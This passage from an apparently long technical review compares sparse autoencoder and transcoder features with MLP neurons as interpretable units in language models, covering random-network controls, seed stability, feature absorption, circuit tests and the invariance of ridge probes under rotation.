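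The advantage is smaller if we read the positive and negative sides of each axis separately. When only one concept is present at a time, the positive side of the horizontal axis responds only to concept 1, the positive side of the vertical axis only to concept 2, and the negative side of the vertical axis only to concept 3. But two axes have only four sides, so if five concepts form a pentagon, as in Elhage and colleagues' small networks, at least one concept has no side that responds only to it. A dictionary with five features can still separate the five concepts when they occur one at a time, if each feature includes a constant of −0.31 to cancel its overlap with its neighbors.

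The loss doesn't always favor the right dictionary. In the three-concept example, the activation vector for concepts 1 and 2 together has length 1. A fourth feature pointing in that direction can rebuild it with a penalty of λ, while separate features for 1 and 2 would incur a penalty of 2λ. If the two concepts occur together often enough, adding a feature for the pair lowers the SAE's loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if they always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

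### Dictionaries against neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. They found features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, and most of their features had no strongly correlated neuron. Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time, to test whether it would work on a much larger model.

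They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these features together accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the features were just copies of neurons. They computed the correlation between a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A neuron that was an equal sum of about 11 independent concepts would have a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. The features did not correlate strongly with any residual stream coordinate either.

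Low correlations show that the features differ from neurons, but not that they are purer. To test purity, Templeton and colleagues compared the auto-interpretability scores of 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher when a language model rated, from 0 to 3, how well the explanation of each feature or neuron fitted the text that activated it.

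This is good evidence that a typical dictionary feature is easier to explain than a typical neuron. It is not strictly a reversal, because the features came from the residual stream and the neurons from MLP layers. Templeton and colleagues did not score the interpretability of the residual stream's own coordinates, which would have allowed a comparison at the same site.

The features were also purer at high activations than at low ones. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones were also on other bridges and tourist attractions. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such interventions show that a feature affects the output, but they don't show that it is pure, because directions that mix concepts can also affect the output.

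Chen and colleagues compared dictionary features with neurons in Gemma 2. Features trained on MLP activations had an average interpretability score of about 0.6, roughly four times that of the neurons. The features and neurons come from the same site in the model, so this comparison is closer to a test of the axes alone. However, Chen and colleagues chose the neurons with a method for locating stored facts, so those neurons may not be typical.

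To test purity more directly, they took features and neurons associated with five kinds of fact and gave the model sets of 2,591 facts in which the share of those five kinds rose from 0 to 100 percent. The features were nearly inactive at zero and became steadily more active as the share rose, while the neurons were active even at zero and changed little. Part of this difference may come from thresholds, because a neuron can have a nonzero value on every input and still vary with only one concept.

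In the 2023 comparison of five sets of axes, dictionaries also led by a wide margin in early layers. The ranking of dictionaries above neurons therefore holds across several models and research groups, but most of the evidence is auto-interpretability scores. Several later studies tested what a high score means.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests whether a dictionary can score well even if the network has learned nothing. The experiment used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main control, the researchers redrew every weight from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then trained a new dictionary for each layer they examined and scored 100 of its features by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the highlighted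 tokens are the right ones.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. When another control gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

The last result suggests that the interpretable features in a random network come from the directions of individual tokens. Even an untrained transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a fixed random direction in the residual stream. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the stream has dimensions, and exactly one of them is the current token at each position. This is an ideal case for a sparse dictionary, much like the three concepts in a plane. In the randomised networks, features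 did tend to be active on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

The random control refutes the claim that a high average score shows the dictionary has found concepts the network learned. It doesn't show that dictionary features are mixed, because a feature that responds only to the word "lion" is pure whether or not the network is trained. It also doesn't reverse the ranking of dictionaries above neurons, because it compares networks rather than sets of axes.

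Supporters of dictionaries can reply that other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries repeatedly on GPT-2 and on a randomised copy, changing only the dictionary's random starting weights. Many features from the trained network reappeared in nearly every run, but few from the random network did, although they could still get high explanation scores.

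The cause of this collapse is uncertain. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionaries had 16,384 features, so each run on the random network may have represented a different selection of tokens. This is untested, but if it is right, features in a random network could be pure despite low stability. Stability is useful for showing that a dictionary reflects training, but it does not measure purity.

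### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They used dictionaries of 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active per token, and compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors are random and fixed, while the encoder learns.
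- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors are random and fixed, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, and guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing score measures whether changing selected features alters one fact without affecting others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

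| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On auto-interpretability, the soft-frozen dictionary scored about 0.87 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. However, the closest match to the trained dictionary was the frozen decoder on probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen dictionary on auto-interpretability and editing (0.73 on editing). No restricted version matches the trained dictionary on every test.

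The gap is wider in a later layer, where trained JumpReLU dictionaries reached a probing accuracy of 0.81 and the best restricted version reached 0.74. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Training can still move the soft-frozen decoder's vectors partway toward concepts. Each unit vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a component of up to 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Its cosine with a concept's direction can therefore rise to about 0.6, compared with a typical 0.02 for a random vector in this model's 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept, probing accuracy fell just from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73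 to 0.68. The high scores therefore do not depend mainly on how far training can move the vectors.

A more serious objection for purity is that both versions with restricted decoders still train the encoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, so it can learn a pure response while the decoder vector remains random. These controls refute the claim that good scores show that the decoder vectors are the network's own concept directions, but they provide little evidence about whether the encoder needs training.

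The frozen encoder tests that directly. Each of its features is a random direction with a learned threshold, and the average feature is active on about 0.2 percent of tokens. This resembles the earlier tests of top examples, where random directions often looked coherent. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Learned encoders thus seem considerably purer than random directions, even when both are active equally rarely. Korznikov and colleagues did not apply the same thresholds to the native coordinates, which would have been a useful comparison.

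Probing scores can also mislead because the best of 73,728 features may match a concept by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by giving each feature an artificial twin that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. On film reviews, 129 of 512 very active features passed the test by predicting sentiment sufficiently better than their twins. A feature for French text would fail this test but could still be perfectly pure, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the remaining 75 percent as noise or spurious correlations.

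### Recovering known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation vector contained about 20 concepts. The dictionaries had the right number of features and level of sparsity.

When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

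When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

Concepts overlap heavily in this test. Overlap with the other concepts present adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to a typical signal of 1, whereas the noise would be about 0.26 for 160 equally strong concepts with random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. However, the concepts in the test were statistically independent, unlike real ones. TopK's near-perfect result also shows that the concepts could be recovered, at least when they were equally common.

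The experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the true concepts. It does not show that real dictionaries find only 7 to 9 percent of a network's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves.

### Same data, different features

If a network had one correct list of concepts and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity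 of at least 0.7 in each.

In a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, 42 percent of the features were shared, compared with 30 percent in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Features without a counterpart in the other dictionary had lower explanation scores on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to formal and legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91 even though its nearest match was unrelated. A feature's dependence on the seed is therefore not evidence that it is mixed, but it does contradict the claim that a single dictionary gives a complete and unique list of the network's concepts.

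The type of dictionary matters a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and used only the decoder vectors to count how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
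|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Longer training lowered the unstable share in the TopK dictionaries until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial defence of unstable dictionaries. They found that removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Among unstable features, 39 percent of explanations mentioned a substring, such as a word fragment, compared with 11 percent among stable ones.

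The unstable features differ between runs, but together they span much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, so they are not random either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 concepts had unrestricted directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other 20 had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing.

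The choice of basis also arises within the dictionary. When many concepts share a plane, different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so each training run may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion with 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did with 50 million. Yet reconstruction and single-feature probing were close to their final levels with the smaller samples. Two dictionaries can therefore score almost equally well while sharing few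 features.

### Splitting, absorption and sharding

Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same concept differently. Paulo and Belrose describe feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary may become several more specific features in a larger one. For example, a feature for bridges might split into separate features for suspension bridges and railway bridges. Each of these could be pure, but the concept "bridge" would no longer have its own axis.

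In feature absorption, a general feature remains in the dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature should also activate on "lion", but the more specific one may activate in its place.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "lion" with both features gives a penalty of 2λ. If the decoder vector of the "lion" feature is instead the sum of both directions, that feature can rebuild the activation alone while the general feature stays inactive. Its decoder vector has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

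Everything that activates the general feature still starts with L, so the feature looks pure in its active examples. But a researcher who uses it to find words starting with L will miss "lion". Absorption therefore lowers completeness more than it lowers disentanglement. It also shows that a feature with a clear explanation can be inactive when its concept is present. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce absorption.

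Zhang and Wang describe a related failure called feature sharding, in which two features have similar decoder vectors but are active in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors had one of only 0.21. In a sample, the features were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active, both vectors usually made the same next word more likely.

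Two features can have separate meanings, judged by the inputs that activate them, and still have nearly the same effect. About 22 percent of feature pairs with similar decoder vectors were active at largely separate positions. In another 15 percent, one feature's active positions lay largely within the other's, which is compatible with absorption.

### Hidden polysemanticity

Most purity scores for dictionaries are averages that weight every feature equally, although some features are active far more often or more strongly than others. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's average share of the total activation on an input and found that the features with the largest shares were less pure than the rest. In a typical dictionary, which had thousands of features, the ten most frequently active accounted for 7.8 percent of the total activation.

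They evaluated more than 600 dictionaries on their test, which involves ranking three passages by activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. Accuracy averaged 61.8 percent for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the others. The difference was about six percentage points for BatchTopK dictionaries and five for TopK. For JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries, the most dominant quarter scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

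A lower score could mean that a feature is hard to describe rather than mixed. Zhang and Wang therefore also tested 210 dictionaries trained on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model was needed. There too, dominant features were less likely to be active within a single concept, after they corrected for how common each concept was. In the language models, the difference remained when they compared features with similar activation frequencies.

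The average difference is small, and Zhang and Wang did not compare the dominant features with neurons, so their finding does not change the ranking of dictionaries above neurons. It does show that a dictionary's average purity does not describe its most active features, which are the ones researchers are most likely to encounter when tracing how a model reached an answer.

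## Why MLP neurons match dictionary features in some tests

Most of the evidence for ranking dictionary features above neurons comes from explanation scores. This ranking supports a common belief that neurons are too mixed to serve as units of explanation, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread among language model neurons. Neurons do much better in other studies from 2026, which measured how many neurons it takes to reproduce a behavior or how many dictionary features are copies of neurons.

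### How to test a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behavior. It consists of nodes, such as neurons or dictionary features, and the connections between them. To test a circuit, researchers replace the value of every node outside it with that node's average over a data set, which removes the information those nodes carry about the current input.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used this test on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a language model should prefer "are" to "is". Let *m* be the strength of that preference, measured as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words. Then

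faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m*₀) / (*m* of the full model − *m*₀)

completeness = (*m* with only the rest intact − *m*₀) / (*m* of the full model − *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the preference when every node has its average value. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because the rest of the network cannot do the task without it. This completeness is unrelated to Eastwood and Williams's score of the same name, and lower is better. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the rest alone by 0.2, and *m*₀ is zero, the circuit has faithfulness 0.9 and completeness 0.05.

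### Basis, reading site and attribution

Arora and colleagues built circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for four sentence templates. For each template, they chose the nodes using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical number, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They gave each node an attribution score, which estimates its contribution to the preference, and added nodes to the circuit starting with the highest scores. They did this for the native coordinates at four sites (MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream) and for public sparse autoencoders at the last three.

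Three things vary across these experiments, and each has a separate effect:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| native coordinates or SAE features | MLP outputs, integrated gradients | SAE circuits are far smaller |
| MLP outputs or MLP activations | native coordinates, integrated gradients | circuits of MLP activations are about 100 times smaller |
| integrated gradients or RelP | MLP activations, native coordinates | RelP closes the remaining gap to SAE circuits |

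With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

Only the comparison at the MLP outputs changes the basis and nothing else, and the dictionary does much better there. The final comparison, in which neurons match dictionary features, uses neurons at one site and dictionary features at others, so it does not strictly reverse that result. But it shows that earlier circuit research represented the native basis poorly by using MLP outputs, where no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate.

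Arora and colleagues think the privileged basis of MLP activations explains the hundredfold difference. But the step from MLP activations to outputs changes both the basis and the number of values, which falls from 14,336 to 4,096. Tracing circuits in randomly rotated MLP activations would isolate the effect of the basis.

The attribution methods differ in how they handle nonlinearities. Integrated gradients changes a node's value in small steps, from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. It computes the gradient of *m* at each step, then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the node's value. Arora and colleagues used ten steps. Such estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

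RelP needs only one gradient. It holds attention weights, the divisors in normalisation layers and part of the MLP's nonlinearity fixed at their values on the current input. The MLP then becomes a product of two linear functions, and multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient would count that product twice. For *y* = *x* · *x* at *x* = 3, the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18, although *y* is only 9. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. These approximations affect only the ranking of nodes, because Arora and colleagues tested every circuit on the original model.

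RelP helped SAE features only slightly at the MLP outputs and not at all in the residual stream. Part of the SAE features' earlier advantage therefore came from a ranking method that worked less well for neurons. Neurons also did well without paired sentences, and in Gemma 2 2B and 9B they performed nearly as well as SAE features.

### What a small circuit shows about purity

A small circuit shows that one behavior depends on few axes, but those axes may also serve other behaviors. For example, if a neuron responds to both plural nouns and bridges, a test on sentences about parents and secretaries will not reveal its response to bridges.

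Some neurons in the agreement circuits look fairly pure, and others don't. One neuron in layer 17 responds positively to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 25, is automatically described as responding positively to the word "Times" and negatively to words that introduce lists. Both are among the most important neurons on the subject noun. The second description may be poor, but the circuit would be just as faithful if the neuron really did mix these unrelated things.

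Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some neurons have describable roles, but it is little evidence about the typical neuron, because the 23 were chosen for their meaningful descriptions.

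*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, shows that neurons can be causally important even when they look mixed. The study ranked neurons by the difference in their activations between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. Changing the top 100 shifted the model's preference by 11.06 points, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Many of the selected neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things when examined alone, and became interpretable only when the study compared their activations across very similar prompts.

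### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each of its features has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, as in a sparse autoencoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how many of these features are copies of single neurons. To compare the two, they needed an encoder vector for each neuron. In current language models, a neuron's activation is usually a product,

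*a* = σ(*g*) *u*, with *g* = *w*_gate · *x* and *u* = *w*_up · *x*

When *g* is large, σ(*g*) is close to *g*, so *a* is close to *gu* and increases fastest in the direction *u* *w*_gate + *g* *w*_up. If *g* and *u* have similar magnitudes, this direction is *w*_up + *w*_gate when *u* is positive and *w*_up − *w*_gate when *u* is negative. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, so the positive and negative sides of a neuron respond to different inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat the two sides as separate units.

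They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. The table shows some of the 13 public transcoders they examined, with a threshold of 0.7:

| Model | Share of dictionary, later layers | Share of active features, earlier layers | Share of active features, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
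| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features make up a small part of each dictionary but are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of the network, they account for more than half of active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. A transcoder and a set of neurons can therefore give similar circuits partly because many of the transcoder's most active features are neurons.

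Dictionary features that match neurons do not copy them exactly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching feature was active in about a third of the contexts where its neuron was active. The feature's threshold removes many of the neuron's weaker activations, which may make the feature purer without changing its direction.

### Which features recur

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different random seeds share only some of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test with TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94 percent of neuron features reappeared with a second seed, compared with about 9 percent of the others. With a million features, the figures were 91 percent and about 1 percent.

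Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most of the features transcoders learn reliably are neuron features, meaning features that match a neuron. This holds for their TopK transcoders but not for JumpReLU transcoders, which make up nearly all the public transcoders in the study. One JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that reappeared and only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore reappeared without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them.

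The second piece of evidence uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how the MLP's output changes when its input changes slightly. In the same layer, the Jacobian of a public JumpReLU transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. So the recurring non-neuron features may reflect stable patterns in the data more than steps in the MLP's computation. However, the test somewhat favors neuron features, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum of contributions from single neurons.

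### MLPs cut down to their most active neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with sparsified MLPs, which keep the values of only the most active neurons, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. They replaced the model's MLPs with each and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The sparsified MLP did badly on its own. After they trained a linear map to correct its output, it preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

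This comparison is somewhat biased against transcoders because the linear map was trained directly to match the original model's predictions, while the transcoders had no such extra training. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer hold most of what the model needs, but not that neurons are inherently better than transcoder features.

A test more relevant to purity gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and had it decide which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. How pure neurons look therefore depends on the range of activations tested as well as on the basis. Even the whole-range test may be lenient towards mixed neurons. If a neuron responded to both dogs and bridges,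 its ten excerpts would show both, and the model could easily match a new excerpt about bridges to it.

Neurons also did better than transcoder features on single-axis probes for 113 classification tasks, in every model tested. In Gemma 3 4B, the mean AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) was 0.88 for neurons and 0.85 for features. Neurons did better even though there were far fewer of them to choose from. However, a probe can score well on an axis that also responds to other concepts.

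### Features that are not neurons

Two-word phrases such as "social security" show most clearly that neurons can nearly match transcoder features in probing tests while being much less pure individually. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these phrases in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Probes with eight neurons reached an AUC of at least 0.98, almost the same as probes with eight transcoder features. They then took the best single neuron and the best single transcoder feature for each phrase and checked whether the text that activated each one most contained the phrase. It did for 76 percent of the phrases when they used transcoder features and for almost none when they used neurons.

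Here the dictionary clearly gives purer axes, though how much purer depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 22 percent for a transcoder trained to work at many dictionary sizes and under 3 percent for an ordinary TopK transcoder. Dictionaries may be less necessary in networks with more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its MLPs into many experts and uses only a few for each token, neurons matched 20 percent of the phrases.

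A transcoder can also separate a concept by combining neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons in layer 22 were active, none of them specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did respond specifically to red. This is only one example, but researchers introduced dictionaries for cases like it. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the original model represents such features.

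### Networks trained for cleaner neurons

Researchers can try to build networks with purer neurons instead of looking for better axes. In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced the usual nonlinearity with a softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each value by its softmax weight within the layer. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns them into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its size, while one spread over four neurons loses three quarters. SoLU reduced the network's performance, and the researchers recovered it by adding a normalisation layer, which can enlarge the small values again. Some features may therefore remain spread over many neurons and become even harder to notice.

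In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They found small circuits that perform simple tasks and have understandable neurons. At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

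*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description and used it to tell ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. The language model was right 87 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss. Guessing would give 50 percent. This comparison shows that training can make neurons easier to describe, but it does not show that neurons are the purest axes in either network.

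### The claim that neurons are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that special training is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. He says researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that early examples of mixed neurons misled the field. He calls this a working hypothesis.

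Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Its last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret, which many researchers blamed on superposition. Cammarata blames the architecture and poor tools. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. If so, a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main problem there. But architectural improvements don't always make neurons easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found fewer concept detectors in AlexNet after adding batch normalisation.

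A famous InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. The neuron counts as mixed if the list of concepts contains only cats and cars, but pure if the list includes the V shape. This explanation is more than a new label only if it predicts new cases, such as the neuron activating for a V shape with no cat or car present, and not activating for a cat or car with no V shape visible.

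The same article reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's objection could hold even if neurons are pure, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together.

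Two later studies offer more systematic support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

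Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Rarely adding two concepts at once is a weaker property than purity, because a neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but they changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

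*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), another study of neurons' outputs, is less favorable. It measures how strongly each neuron's output vector promotes every word in the vocabulary, then computes the kurtosis of these values, which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few words. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that each promote a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 percent in OLMo. By this measure, neurons with such focused outputs are uncommon, though a neuron for a broad concept could also have low kurtosis because it promotes many related words.

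## Linear probes and learned rotations

A linear probe is trained on labeled examples of a concept chosen in advance, whereas neurons, principal components and dictionary features are defined without choosing a concept first. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs, a weighted sum of the layer's coordinates is enough to read the concept. This doesn't show that any axis is pure. Every neuron could respond to hundreds of concepts and the probe could still be perfect, because it can combine the neurons so that their responses to other concepts cancel.

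### Why ordinary probe accuracy cannot favor a basis

Put the activation vectors in a matrix *X*, with one row per input, and the labels in a vector *y*. Ridge regression chooses the weights *w* that minimize

|*y* − *Xw*|² + λ|*w*|²

where λ penalizes large weights. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. The solution is

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

Now rotate the axes, which replaces *X* with *XQ* for some orthogonal matrix *Q*. The new weights are

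*w*′ = (*Q*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*XQ* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*y* = *Q*ᵀ*w*

and the new predictions are *XQw*′ = *XQQ*ᵀ*w* = *Xw*, the same as before. The weights rotate with the axes, and the penalty doesn't change because rotation preserves length. The same argument covers logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. It fails if the researcher first rescales every coordinate to equal variance and λ is above zero, because that rescaling depends on the axes.

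If a ridge probe is 99 percent accurate on a layer's neurons, a ridge probe trained on any random rotation of them will be just as accurate, so this accuracy is not evidence that the neurons are better axes.

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, and this sum does depend on the axes. In the earlier example of two independent concepts, a probe for A needs the weights (1, 0) on the native axes and (0.71, −0.71) on the axes *u* and *v*. Both sets of squares sum to 1, but the absolute values sum to 1 on the native axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. Suppose the probe minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.135 times the sum of absolute weights. On the native axes its weight for A shrinks to 0.25, so it still detects A. On the rotated axes both weights shrink to zero, and the probe makes the same prediction for every input. The difference can be much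 larger in a real layer, because the absolute weights of a unit-length direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates sum to 64.

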